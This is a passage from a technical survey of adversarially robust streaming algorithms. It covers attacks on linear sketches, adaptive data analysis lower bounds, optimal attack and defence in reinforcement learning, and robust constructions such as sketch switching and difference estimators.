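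### How many queries it takes

A sketch that is certain to fail eventually may still be useful if it answers enough queries first. A sketch with $r$ rows can answer a number of queries roughly proportional to $r$ by using a fresh block of rows for each one. Adding noise to the answers, so that each reveals less about the matrix, increases the number to about $r^2$ at constant accuracy. Until recently it was unclear whether a better matrix or a better way of answering could allow more queries than this.

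Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *The Cost of Compression*, came close to settling the question with an attack of about $r^2$ queries on any linear sketch. It guarantees one of two outcomes: the algorithm makes many errors, or the attack produces an input that would defeat the best estimator for its query distribution. In the second case, the algorithm under attack may itself have made no mistake. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed that loophole. For relative error of order $\varepsilon$ and $n>40r$, their attack needs

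$$O\big(r+\varepsilon^2r^2\log(2+\varepsilon^2r)\big)$$

queries. With probability at least 0.9 it ends with a batch of queries in which almost half the answers are wrong. This fraction can't be pushed above one half, because an algorithm that answers "small" or "large" by tossing a coin is wrong at most half the time on average.

| Attack | Target | Queries at constant accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
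| Ben-Eliezer and colleagues | AMS sketch with its usual estimate | order $r$ | a wrong answer |
| Hardt and Woodruff | any linear sketch, with an answering rule fixed during each round | polynomial in $r$ | inputs with a constant error rate |
| *The Cost of Compression* | any linear sketch and answering rule | about $r^2$ | many errors, or an input that defeats the best estimator |
| Cohen and Stemmer | any linear sketch and answering rule | about $r^2\log r$ | a batch with nearly half the answers wrong |

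In Cohen and Stemmer's attack, the defender does not see the input itself, but it knows the matrix, the attack algorithm, the full history and the distribution of the next query, and it may change its answering rule after every query. The attack still succeeds because correct answers are necessarily correlated with the random noise that the attacker puts into its queries. The attacker uses these correlations to reshape the noise from round to round, until noise in the sketch hides the difference between small and large inputs.

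Requiring higher accuracy makes the problem worse. The usual size for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rows, and at that size the formula gives only on the order of $r$ queries. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring the constant, it gives about 210 queries for 100 rows and about 4.6 million for 10,000 rows. Adding rows therefore extends the sketch's lifetime faster than it does for the plain AMS sketch, provided the defender also uses a good answering rule. Each query here is a complete vector, and in a stream the adversary may need up to about $40r$ updates to move from one query to the next, so the sketch lasts longer when measured in updates.

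Distinct-item counting has a similar limit. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) reports attacks that use about $r^2$ queries, where $r$ is the sketch size, against essentially all linear sketches for this problem and against "composable" sketches, which can be merged.

### Adaptive data analysis

The same difficulty arises in ordinary statistics. In adaptive data analysis, an analyst repeatedly asks what fraction of a population has some property, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. A mechanism answers all the questions from one random sample, and every answer must be within $\alpha$ of the true population fraction.

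Reporting the fraction in the sample works well if the questions are fixed in advance, but a simple strategy can make it fail if they are not. Suppose that people have 1,001 independent yes-or-no attributes, each present in exactly half the population, and that the sample contains 100 people. The analyst asks about each attribute, notes whether more or less than half the sample has it, and then asks how many people match the sample's majority on more than half of the attributes. The answer is 50% in the population but about 99% in the sample, because each person in the sample helped to determine those majorities and so matches each one with probability about 54%. If 1,002 questions are fixed in advance, a standard inequality puts every answer within 23 percentage points of the truth with probability 95%.

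This attack resembles the one on the AMS sketch, with the sample in place of the signs. Lower bounds by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman, as stated by Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, extend it to every mechanism. To answer $q$ adaptive questions, the sample size must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{\min\big(\sqrt q,\ \sqrt{\log|\mathcal U|}\big)}{\alpha}+\frac1{\alpha^2},$$

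up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal U$ is the set of possible data points. The sample therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of questions. With questions fixed in advance, it grows only with the logarithm. The growth stops once $q$ exceeds $\log|\mathcal U|$, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe one data point, but taking advantage of this may require an enormous amount of computation. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, summarise the practical limit: no computationally efficient mechanism can answer more than about $N^2$ adaptive questions from $N$ samples.

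The proofs use encryption to force the mechanism to answer from its sample alone. Each possible data point has its own key, and the mechanism has keys only for the points in its sample. The analyst encrypts every question so that the mechanism can evaluate it only on those points. The mechanism's accurate answers gradually reveal which points are in the sample. Once the analyst has identified them, it can ask about a property that is common in the sample and rare elsewhere.

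The square-root bound is nearly tight, because the new mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues needs about $\sqrt q/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ samples. For a million questions and $\alpha=0.1$, this is about 10,000 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while drawing a fresh sample for every question would need about 100 million.

### A problem that only adaptation makes hard

The lower bounds for linear sketches don't apply to other algorithms. Kaplan and colleagues used adaptive data analysis to construct a streaming problem that is easy on fixed streams but hard for every robust algorithm, linear or not. The first $N$ items in the stream are data points, and the later items describe questions, each asking what fraction of the points have a given property. After each complete question, the algorithm must give an approximate answer.

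On a fixed stream, a small random sample of the data points is enough. An adaptive adversary can act as the analyst, but the two problems differ because the streaming algorithm has to be right about the data points in the stream, whereas the lower bound concerns the population they came from.

Kaplan and colleagues use a counting argument to relate the fraction among the data points to the fraction in the population. Once the adversary's strategy and the algorithm's later random numbers are fixed, the conversation after the last data point depends only on the algorithm's memory at that moment. With $b$ bits of memory, at most $2^b$ conversations are possible, few enough to treat all their lists of questions as if they had been fixed in advance. With high probability, for every question on every list, the two fractions differ by at most about $\sqrt{b/N}$, plus a small term for the number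 of questions. With 1,000 bits and a million data points, $\sqrt{b/N}$ is about 0.03. A robust streaming algorithm with little memory would therefore also be a good mechanism for adaptive data analysis, and it would answer more questions than the lower bound allows.

This argument rules out only efficient algorithms, because an algorithm with enough computing power could break the encryption. Kaplan and colleagues replace the encryption with a scheme from the bounded-storage model of cryptography, in which two parties use a short shared key to extract secret bits from a long public stream of random bits. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power but limited memory cannot store enough of the stream to recover the secret. Here the eavesdropper is the streaming algorithm, whose memory is limited by assumption.

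Their theorem states that, for every $w$, there is a problem on streams of length $O(w^5)$ for which every algorithm needs at least $w$ bits of memory against an adaptive adversary, but $O(\log^2w)$ bits are enough on fixed streams. This gap is exponential. For $w$ of about a million, $\log_2^2w$ is about 400.

However, the theorem concerns an artificial problem built to contain encrypted questions. For a more natural version, Kaplan and colleagues prove only the weaker result about efficient algorithms. The correct answer in their problem also changes abruptly with nearly every question, up to about $w^2$ times. When a stream only adds items, a quantity such as $F_2$ grows steadily and can double only a limited number of times. For such quantities, the theorem does not rule out robust algorithms that use little memory.

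Woodruff and Zhou present a separation for a more familiar problem, graph colouring. The stream consists of the edges of a graph, and the algorithm must colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Every colouring it publishes therefore reveals pairs of vertices that have no edge between them. If 1,000 vertices share 10 colours, at least 49,500 pairs have matching colours, about a tenth of all pairs. An adaptive adversary can add edges between matching vertices, forcing the algorithm to publish a new colouring and reveal more missing edges. An algorithm with little memory can't store enough about the graph to keep doing this without a mistake. The formal proof starts from a communication problem called multiple subset avoidance, in which one party must name sets that avoid another party's hidden set. Allowing more colours makes the task easier because each colouring can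 reveal fewer pairs, as few as 4,500 with 100 colours.

### When the adversary sees the internal state

According to Woodruff and Zhou, Ajtai and colleagues showed that no algorithm, linear or not, can in general estimate norms with memory that grows more slowly than $n$ if the adversary can read that memory. An adversary with unlimited computing power can examine every possible continuation of the stream and choose one that makes the current memory contents produce a wrong estimate. The contents must therefore work for nearly every continuation, which is close to what a deterministic algorithm has to achieve. Deterministic algorithms for $F_2$ need memory proportional to $n$.

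Limiting the adversary's computing power restores some of the lost guarantees. A small matrix always has short non-zero vectors in its kernel, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find one when the matrix is random and the arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap around at a fixed value. If they are right and the counts are small, an all-zero sketch is reliable evidence of an all-zero input, even when the adversary can see the matrix.

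This is enough to recover sparse vectors, those with few non-zero counts, and to estimate norms very roughly. For counts of size at most $M$ and a sketch of dimension $r$, Woodruff and Zhou give an approximation factor of $M\sqrt{n/r}$. A simple construction shows how such a factor can arise. It divides the $n$ items into $r$ blocks of $n/r$ and tests whether each block is all zeros. If $z$ blocks are non-zero, then $F_2$ is at least $z$ and at most $zM^2n/r$, so the norm is known to within a factor of $M\sqrt{n/r}$. With a million items, counts up to 10 and $r=10{,}000$, the factor is 100. The attack on linear sketches does not contradict this guarantee, because the attacker may use large counts and the guarantee weakens as $M$ grows.

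### The best attack on a policy

For policies, the corresponding questions are how hard it is to find the worst attack and the best defence. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, answer both for environments with finitely many states. The attacker can change the observation, the action, the reward or the environment's true state, within a set of changes permitted at each step.

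Once the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. From its point of view, the victim is just another part of the environment. Its state is whatever has happened so far in the current step, its action is the change it makes, and its reward is typically the negative of the victim's. In the simplest observation attack, where the agent normally observes the true state $s$ and the attacker shows it $s^\dagger$ instead, the environment moves to the next state $s'$ with probability

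$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s^\dagger)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The victim chooses its action based on the false state, but the environment responds based on the true one. An attacker that knows both $\pi$ and $P$ can compute the best attack in polynomial time with standard planning methods. An attacker that knows neither can learn the attack by trial and error if it can watch the victim and the environment interact. Here, the limit on changes applies to each step separately. The same scheme could handle a budget for the whole episode if the attacker's state included the remaining budget, though this would make the problem larger.

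McMahan and colleagues demonstrate this on a $10\times10$ grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach the opposite corner without touching lava. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The optimal observation attack reduces this to $-100$ by leading the agent into lava, and the optimal action attack reduces it to $-160$.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states and observations. That number is small for a grid, but a single $84\times84$ video game image with 256 shades of grey has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible values. At that scale, attackers train neural networks to approximate the best attack, with no guarantee of finding it.

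### The best defence

The defender has to choose a policy before the attacker responds. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then picks its best reply. Against an attacker that only wants to do harm, the defender looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ V(\pi,\nu),$$

where $\nu$ is the attacker's strategy and $V$ is the victim's expected return. Committing first protects the defender from an arms race, since the value holds against every permitted attack. In general the best defence also needs a memory of past observations, because the current one may be false.

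Finding this defence is NP-hard when the attacker can change observations, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. McMahan and colleagues state the result even for near-optimal defences and even for Markovian policies, which look only at the current observation.

Their proof starts from a planning problem in which the agent sees only part of the state, so that several rooms of a building might look identical. Such problems are already known to be NP-hard. The proof then supposes that the agent could see the full state, but that an attacker always replaces it with the partial view. The attacker can do nothing else, so the best defence is exactly the best policy for the original problem. The hardness therefore comes from the agent's incomplete information, and it would remain if a broken sensor produced the same false observations.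 The proof relies on earlier theorems showing that near-optimal deterministic policies are hard to find, but for randomised policies the cited result covers only the exact optimum.

If the agent sees the true state and the attacker cannot change what it sees, the problem becomes tractable. The two sides then take turns with everything in view, and the defender can work backwards from the last step. For attacks that replace the agent's action $a$ with some permitted $a^\dagger$, the value of state $s$ at step $h$ is

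$$V_h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{a^\dagger}\Big[R_h(s,a^\dagger)+\mathbb E\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

McMahan and colleagues prove that optimal Markovian defences can be computed in polynomial time against any combination of attacks on actions, rewards and true states. Each step requires comparing only finitely many options. Their method excludes only observation attacks.

### Memory and computation

The obstacles in the two fields are different. Under the bounds for linear sketches and for the problem of Kaplan and colleagues, an algorithm below the required size stores too little information to answer correctly, and faster computers can't change that. The NP-hardness of defence concerns only the search for a good policy. An optimal defence exists, and someone who found it could store and reuse it. The hardness result also rules out an efficient search only if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution,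 which is widely believed but unproven.

The proofs also differ in scope. The theorem on linear sketches shows that every sketch below the stated size has an attack that works. An NP-hardness proof shows only that no efficient method handles every task, assuming P ≠ NP, and many individual tasks may be easy. It also doesn't show whether a particular task has a good defence. In the grid example, the defended policy walks between the two unmonitored regions without entering either and still earns the full 3 points under the strongest attack. Other tasks may have no good defence, however much computation is used, because the attacker's permitted changes are too powerful.

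Certificates also remain possible, because finding the best policy is much harder than proving a lower bound for an existing one. For small problems, the attacker's planning calculation provides such a bound, even under observation attacks.

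## Proven methods for streams that only add items

An algorithm could withstand every adaptive adversary by running a separate sketch for each answer and discarding the sketch once its answer is public. No update would then depend on the random choices of a sketch still in use. But a stream of a million updates would need a million sketches. When a stream only adds items, nearly all of these sketches would be unnecessary, because a quantity such as $F_2$ can only grow, and an approximate answer stays correct until the quantity has grown noticeably.

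### Counting the changes

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues count how often the answer has to change with a quantity called the flip number, $\lambda$. Let $y_0,y_1,\dots,y_m$ be the true values after each of $m$ updates. The flip number is the largest $k$ for which one can pick $k$ moments $i_1<\dots<i_k$ such that each picked value lies outside the permitted error around the next one:

$$y_{i_{j-1}}\notin\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,y_{i_j},\ (1+\varepsilon)\,y_{i_j}\big].$$

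In a stream of a million different items, $F_2$ runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,000,000. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every update changes the answer at first, and the picked values are 0, 1, 2, …, 9. The next is 11, because 9 is still within 10% of 10. Then come 13, 15, 17, 19 and 22, and the gaps keep widening. After 500,000, for example, $F_2$ has to pass 555,555 before the next change. The full list has 115 values, so the answer changes 114 times in a million updates.

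The same reasoning limits the number of changes for any stream that only adds items. With $n$ possible items and counts of at most $M$, $F_2$ is at least 1 after the first update and never exceeds $nM^2$. It must grow by a factor of at least $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ before each later change, so there can be at most about $\ln(nM^2)/\varepsilon$ changes. For a million items with counts up to a million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is just over 400. When $M$ is polynomial in $n$, the bound is of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$.

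To benefit from this, an algorithm has to keep its published answer steady. After each update, it compares that answer with its internal estimate. If the two are within a relative distance of $\varepsilon/2$, it repeats the old answer, and otherwise it publishes the new estimate. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that if the internal estimates are always within $\varepsilon/8$ of the truth, the published answers are always within $\varepsilon$ and change at most as many times as the flip number for tolerance $\varepsilon/8$. The finer tolerance allows up to about eight times as many changes, a constant factor that the comparisons below omit.

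An adversary learns very little from a repeated answer. In the attack on the AMS sketch that used only insertions, the adversary had to detect changes of about 1 in an estimate near 100,000, and repeating the same answer hides these changes. But repeating answers does not prove an algorithm robust, because when the answer changes still depends on the sketch's random choices.

### Sketch switching

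Sketch switching, the first of two general methods from Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, deals with this leak by using each sketch for one change only:

1. The algorithm starts $\lambda$ independent sketches and feeds every update to all of them.
2. One sketch is active. The algorithm repeats its published answer for as long as that answer agrees with the active sketch's estimate.
3. When they disagree, it publishes the active sketch's estimate, retires that sketch and activates the next one.

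The proof can assume that the adversary is deterministic, because if a randomized adversary wins with some probability, at least one fixed outcome of its coin tosses wins with at least that probability. Suppose the fourth sketch has just set the answer to 1,000 and the fifth has become active. Until the answer changes, the adversary sends the same updates it would send if the answer stayed at 1,000 forever. That hypothetical stream may depend on the first four sketches but not on the random choices of the fifth, so the ordinary guarantee for fixed streams applies to the fifth sketch. The real stream departs from the hypothetical one only once the fifth sketch has changed the answer, and the algorithm does not use that sketch again.

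Each sketch must be accurate at every moment of one fixed stream. If each fails with probability at most $\delta/\lambda$, all of them succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. The memory is about $\lambda$ times that of a single sketch.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues reduce the number of sketches by reusing them. The algorithm clears each retired sketch, gives it new random numbers and puts it at the back of the queue. A restarted sketch has missed the beginning of the stream, but the missed part has little effect on its estimate if the norm (the square root of $F_2$) has grown by a factor of $100/\varepsilon$ before the sketch is used again. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the norm must grow by a factor of 1,000, which takes about 73 increases of 10%, so about 73 sketches are enough for a stream of any length. In general, the number of sketches falls from order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ to order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$.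 The method relies on growth because in a shrinking stream the missed part could become most of what remains.

### Bounded computation paths

The second method keeps a single sketch and makes its failure probability extremely small. Against a deterministic adversary, the sequence of published answers determines the whole stream. If the answers change at most $\lambda$ times, there are at most about

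$$\binom{m}{\lambda}\,T^{\lambda}$$

such sequences, where $T$ is the number of values that an answer can take. The binomial coefficient counts the possible times of the changes, and $T^\lambda$ counts the possible new answers. The adversary therefore has a long but finite list of streams it could produce, and that list does not depend on the sketch's random choices. A sketch that is accurate on every stream in the list is accurate against the adversary.

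With a million updates, 100 changes and a million possible answers, the list has about $10^{1042}$ streams. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, the sketch may fail on any single stream with probability at most $10^{-1044}$. The memory of standard $F_2$ algorithms grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, so lowering $\delta$ from 1% to $10^{-1044}$ multiplies the memory by about 520.

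Sketch switching would need about 100 copies for the same 100 changes, but for $F_2$ it usually uses less memory. Bounded computation paths is better when the application requires a very small failure probability, because the algorithm then has to achieve one anyway. It can also be much faster, because it updates only one sketch when an item arrives, whereas sketch switching updates every copy. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use it with a specially designed algorithm to count distinct items in a time per update that, for fixed $\varepsilon$, grows only with powers of $\log\log n$.

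The argument also works for answers that are not single numbers. Woodruff and Zhou apply it to a table whose rows, each with $d$ entries, arrive one at a time. The task is to maintain a much smaller table that preserves the lengths of all weighted sums of the columns. If the algorithm republishes the smaller table only when one of the full table's singular values has grown by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, it republishes at most on the order of $(d/\varepsilon)\log n$ times.

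### Hiding random choices with differential privacy

Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, let the algorithm consult the same sketches again and again by publishing only a noisy summary of them. Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomized algorithm $\mathcal A$ is $(\eta,\beta)$-differentially private if, for every two databases $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one row and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

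$$\Pr[\mathcal A(S)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\eta}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(S')\in E]+\beta.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=0$, if an outcome has probability 50%, changing one person's record can raise that probability to at most about 50.5%. So the output reveals very little about any one record. In the streaming algorithm, each record in the "database" is the random string used by one sketch. The privacy protects these strings, not the items in the stream.

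The algorithm runs $k$ independent sketches, each of which is accurate on a fixed stream with probability at least 9/10. After every update it does the following:

1. It counts how many sketches disagree with the published answer, and adds random noise to the count.
2. If the noisy count is below a threshold of about $k/2$, to which it has also added noise, it repeats the old answer.
3. Otherwise it publishes a new answer, which it obtains from the sketches' estimates with a differentially private method for finding an approximate median.

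The sparse vector technique, a known result on differential privacy, shows that only the rounds in which the answer changes add to the privacy loss. If each change has privacy parameter $\eta_0$, the parameter for all $\lambda$ changes grows roughly as $\eta_0\sqrt\lambda$, because the separate leaks partly cancel. To keep the total fixed, $\eta_0$ has to shrink as $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which makes the noise grow as $\sqrt\lambda$. The number of sketches, $k$, must be large compared with the noise, or the count and the median would be meaningless, so $k$ also grows as $\sqrt\lambda$.

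It remains to show that the sketches are accurate on a stream chosen by someone who has seen all these answers. Hassidim and colleagues use a theorem from adaptive data analysis: a property chosen by a differentially private computation holds about as often in the sample as in the population the sample was drawn from. The sample is the $k$ random strings, the population is all possible strings, and the property is "a sketch with this string is accurate on the current stream". For any fixed stream, at least 90% of all strings have this property. If the total privacy parameter is at most 1/100, at least 80% of the $k$ sketches are accurate at every moment, even though the adversary chose the stream. An approximate median of the $k$ estimates is therefore accurate too.

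For 100 changes, sketch switching without restarts needs roughly 100 sketches, and the square-root bound gives roughly 10, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. These figures show only how the number of sketches grows with the number of changes. The constants in the proof of the square-root bound are so large that, for 100 changes in a million updates and a failure probability of 1%, the proof requires about 13 million sketches, more than one per update. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number, but the proof does not show that 10 sketches, or even 100, would be enough.

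For $F_2$, the method's memory bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-2.5}\log^4 m$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}\log n$ for sketch switching with restarts. With $m$ and $n$ both equal to one million, logarithms to base 2 and other factors ignored, the first bound is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 64 million. At that accuracy, an exact count of every item would take far less memory than either algorithm. The method is therefore more useful for problems in which the answer changes very often. For some of these, the square-root overhead is the best possible, because, as Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out, the artificial problem that Kaplan and colleagues built from adaptive data analysis requires an overhead of this kind.

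### Difference estimators

When $F_2$ grows from 100 to 101, sketch switching estimates the entire total again with a full sketch. But if the algorithm already has an accurate estimate of the 100, it only needs to estimate the increase of 1, and a 50% error in the increase is only about a 0.5% error in the total. *Tight Bounds for Adversarially Robust Streams and Sliding Windows via Difference Estimators* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2020) builds a method on this observation.

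Let $u$ be the counts at some earlier moment and $v$ the counts of the items that have arrived since. A difference estimator approximates $F(u+v)-F(u)$ to within $\varepsilon F(u)$, provided that the difference is at most $\gamma F(u)$. For $F_2$ the difference is

$$F_2(u+v)-F_2(u)=2\sum_i u_iv_i+F_2(v).$$

AMS counters can estimate both terms. If a, b and c have signs $+,-,+$ and counts 3, 1 and 1, the counter is $3-1+1=3$. A second counter with the same signs then starts from zero, and one more a raises it to 1. The estimated increase in $F_2$ is twice the product of the two counters plus the square of the second, or $2\times3\times1+1^2=7$, which matches the actual increase from 11 to 18. The estimate is right on average, though it can be off in any single case.

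Small differences take fewer counters to estimate. The error in the product is proportional to $\|u\|_2\|v\|_2$, and $\|v\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt\gamma\,\|u\|_2$. The sketch therefore needs only the coarser accuracy $\varepsilon/\sqrt\gamma$, which takes on the order of $\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ counters instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

However, errors would accumulate if the algorithm added up a long chain of small differences, so Woodruff and Zhou group the steps into blocks according to the binary digits of the step number. Suppose that $\varepsilon=1/128$ and that $F_2$ doubles in 128 equal steps. Six is 4 + 2, so the answer at step 6 is the starting value, plus one estimate of the growth over steps 1 to 4, plus another for steps 5 and 6. The answer at step 7 adds an estimate for the seventh step. No answer needs more than seven blocks. Each block has its own sketch. When the algorithm first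 publishes an answer that uses a block's estimate, it stores the estimate as a number and never reads that sketch again, so the proof for sketch switching carries over.

In this example there are 64 blocks of one step, 32 blocks of two steps, and so on up to one block of 64 steps. A one-step block takes 1/128 of the space of a full sketch and a two-step block takes 2/128, so the blocks of each length together take half the space of a full sketch. The seven lengths take the space of 3.5 full sketches and the starting value takes one more, for a total of 4.5, compared with 128 for sketch switching. The real saving is smaller because each block must be more accurate than $\varepsilon$ for the sum to stay within $\varepsilon$.

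### Memory for the second moment

The table gives the bounds for estimating $F_2$ to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ throughout a stream that only adds items and has length polynomial in $n$. It leaves out constants and factors of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\log\log n$.

| Method | Memory in bits | Withstands an adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Best known randomized algorithm for fixed streams | $\varepsilon^{-2}\log n$ | no guarantee |
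| Any deterministic algorithm | at least order $n$ | yes |
| Sketch switching | $\varepsilon^{-3}\log^2 n$ | yes |
| Sketch switching with restarts | $\varepsilon^{-3}\log n$ | yes |
| Bounded computation paths | $\varepsilon^{-3}\log^3 n$ | yes, with a minute failure probability |
| Differential privacy | $\varepsilon^{-2.5}\log^4 n$ | yes |
| Difference estimators | $\varepsilon^{-2}\log n$ | yes |

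Difference estimators match the memory for fixed streams up to the omitted factors, so handling adaptive streams adds almost no memory asymptotically, but those factors matter at ordinary accuracies. The full bound for difference estimators multiplies the memory for a fixed stream by $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$, and the bound for sketch switching with restarts multiplies it by $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With logarithms to base 2, these factors are about 1,950 and 660 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. They are equal at about $\varepsilon=0.001$, and difference estimators have the lower bound only for smaller errors. Both formulas also hide unknown constants, so they don't show which method would use less memory in practice.

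For counting distinct items, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues avoid nearly all the extra memory by assuming the adversary has limited computing power. Their algorithm uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient adversary can distinguish from random ones. They suggest the standard cipher AES as a practical choice. The algorithm uses as much memory as the best one for fixed streams, up to constant factors, but its guarantee depends on the cipher remaining unbroken.

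### Existing methods that were already robust

Some algorithms are robust without conversion. *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2021) studies algorithms that keep each arriving item with a probability that depends on how much it matters to the task. For example, in clustering, a point far from all earlier points is more likely to be kept. The adversary can influence this probability because it chooses the point and its earlier choices affected the stored data. But, as in Bernoulli sampling, it can't predict the random draw that follows. An unusual item also gets a high probability of being kept as soon as it appears, whereas a linear sketch can't adjust its matrix to the items that arrive.

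Merge and reduce, a common technique, is also robust. It divides the stream into blocks and replaces each block with a coreset, a small weighted subset that gives nearly the same clustering cost or regression error as the full block. It then merges coresets in pairs and reduces each merged pair to a new coreset. The algorithm draws the random numbers for each coreset only after the data being summarised have arrived, so the adversary can't fit those data to the random numbers. Braverman and colleagues prove that merge and reduce turns any method for building coresets of stored data into a robust streaming algorithm. Their result covers $k$-means clustering, linear regression and principal component analysis, among other tasks.

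Robustness can still depend on the data. For one of the linear regression algorithms, the bound on the number of sampled rows is proportional to the condition number, which measures how close the columns are to being redundant. An adversary can make this bound very large by sending nearly redundant columns. The bound for merge and reduce depends only logarithmically on the condition number, but it has more factors of $\log n$.

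Braverman and colleagues also report experiments in which their sampling algorithms withstood several adversarial attacks and some common existing algorithms did not. These failures show that the weakness occurs in practice as well as in theory. The results for their own algorithms add less, since the theorems already cover every attack in the model.

### What the theorems assume

The conversion methods all assume that the adversary sees only the published answers. An adversary that could read the algorithm's memory would know the random signs of the queued sketches, and it would see the individual estimates despite the noise in the published median.

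The methods also need a bound on how many times the answer can change, because it determines how many sketches to run, how small to make the failure probability or how much noise to add, depending on the method. If the answer changes more often than planned, sketch switching without restarts runs out of sketches, and the algorithm of Hassidim and colleagues halts. The methods can also handle quantities that rise and fall. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues do this for the entropy of the item counts by showing that it can't change substantially too many times while the stream only adds items.

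Deletions remove this bound. If an adversary repeatedly inserts and deletes one item, $F_2$ alternates between 1 and 0, and the correct answer changes with every update. An algorithm can handle this stream easily by storing the few non-zero counts exactly, but the answer can also change often when many counts are non-zero. Suppose 100 items each keep a count of 1. Inserting ten copies of another item raises $F_2$ from 100 to 200, and deleting those copies lowers it to 100 again. Each cycle takes 20 updates and changes the answer twice, so a million updates produce 100,000 changes.

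*Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) shows that an adversary needs very little memory to do this. Against an algorithm that estimates $F_2$ correctly throughout, an adversary with one bit of memory can force on the order of $m^{1-c/2}$ changes while keeping at least on the order of $m^c$ counts non-zero after the first $m^c$ rounds, for any constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The example has the same rate, with $m=10^6$ and $c=1/3$. Even an adversary with no memory between rounds can force on the order of $m^{1-c}$ changes for any $c$ below 1/2. For 100,000 changes, sketch switching would need about 100,000 sketches, and it could no longer restart old ones because the total may shrink. The differential privacy method would need only about the square root of that number, or 316, before logarithmic and constant factors. It is therefore much better suited to streams with deletions,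 although its memory still grows as a power of the stream's length.

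## Proven methods for streams that add and remove items

Until 2026, every known robust algorithm for long streams with deletions needed memory that grew as a power of the stream's length. Most earlier work focused on lowering the exponent.

### Sparse and dense counts

When the answer can change with every update, the differential privacy method needs about $\sqrt m$ sketches for a stream of $m$ updates. Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak (2021) noticed in *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* that $F_2$ can change this often only while few items have non-zero counts. If $T$ counts are non-zero, $F_2$ is at least $T$, so its square root, the norm, is at least $\sqrt T$. Inserting or deleting one copy of an item changes the norm by at most 1, so changing $F_2$ by a constant factor takes at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ updates.

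Their algorithm therefore works in two modes. While few counts are non-zero, it stores them all exactly, which takes memory of order $T$. When more than about $4T$ are non-zero, it switches to the differential privacy method but consults the sketches only once every $\sqrt T$ updates or so. That makes about $m/\sqrt T$ consultations, and the number of sketches is the square root of this. If the number of non-zero counts later drops to about $2T$, the algorithm reconstructs them from a sparse-recovery sketch, a linear sketch from which any vector with few non-zero entries can be read off exactly. The best threshold makes the two modes equally expensive:

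$$T=\sqrt{m/\sqrt T}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T=m^{2/5}.$$

For a million updates this is about 250, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt m$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For counting distinct items, the same calculation gives a smaller bound of $m^{1/3}$, or 100, because changing a count of $T$ by a constant factor takes on the order of $T$ updates. The bound for $F_2$ requires updates of bounded size, since a single update that inserted a thousand copies of an item could change $F_2$ sharply.

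Woodruff and Zhou refined this technique in *Adversarially Robust Dense-Sparse Tradeoffs via Heavy-Hitters*, but the memory was still a power of the stream length $m$. Once $m$ exceeds $n^{5/2}$, where $n$ is the number of possible items, $m^{2/5}$ exceeds $n$ and storing every count would take less memory. For a million possible items, this happens after $10^{15}$ updates, which would take about 32 years at a million updates per second. The theoretical question was therefore how much memory is needed for streams whose length is an arbitrary polynomial in $n$.

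The prevailing conjecture was that on such streams every robust algorithm that estimates $F_p$ to within a constant factor needs memory proportional to $n$, and the attacks on linear sketches seemed to support it. As late as November 2025, *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* called the memory needed for this problem arguably the most interesting open question in the field. Methods that use only how often a problem's answer changes need memory of at least roughly the square root of the number of changes, so Ben-Eliezer and colleagues had suggested that further progress would probably have to exploit something specific to moments.

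### The missing cross term

Gribelyuk and colleagues refuted the conjecture in a February 2026 paper for STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. They used the geometry of $F_2$, which is a squared Euclidean length.

A stream can be split at some moment, with $z$ the vector of counts from the earlier part and $q$ the vector of changes since then, so that the current counts are $z+q$. One sketch, $A$, has been running from the beginning, and another, $B$, starts at the split with new random signs. The adversary has had no chance to learn anything about $B$, but $B$ does not include $z$, which may make up most of the current counts when the stream allows deletions.

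The obvious estimate takes the length of $z$ from $A$, the length of $q$ from $B$, and adds the squares. Multiplying out shows what this leaves out:

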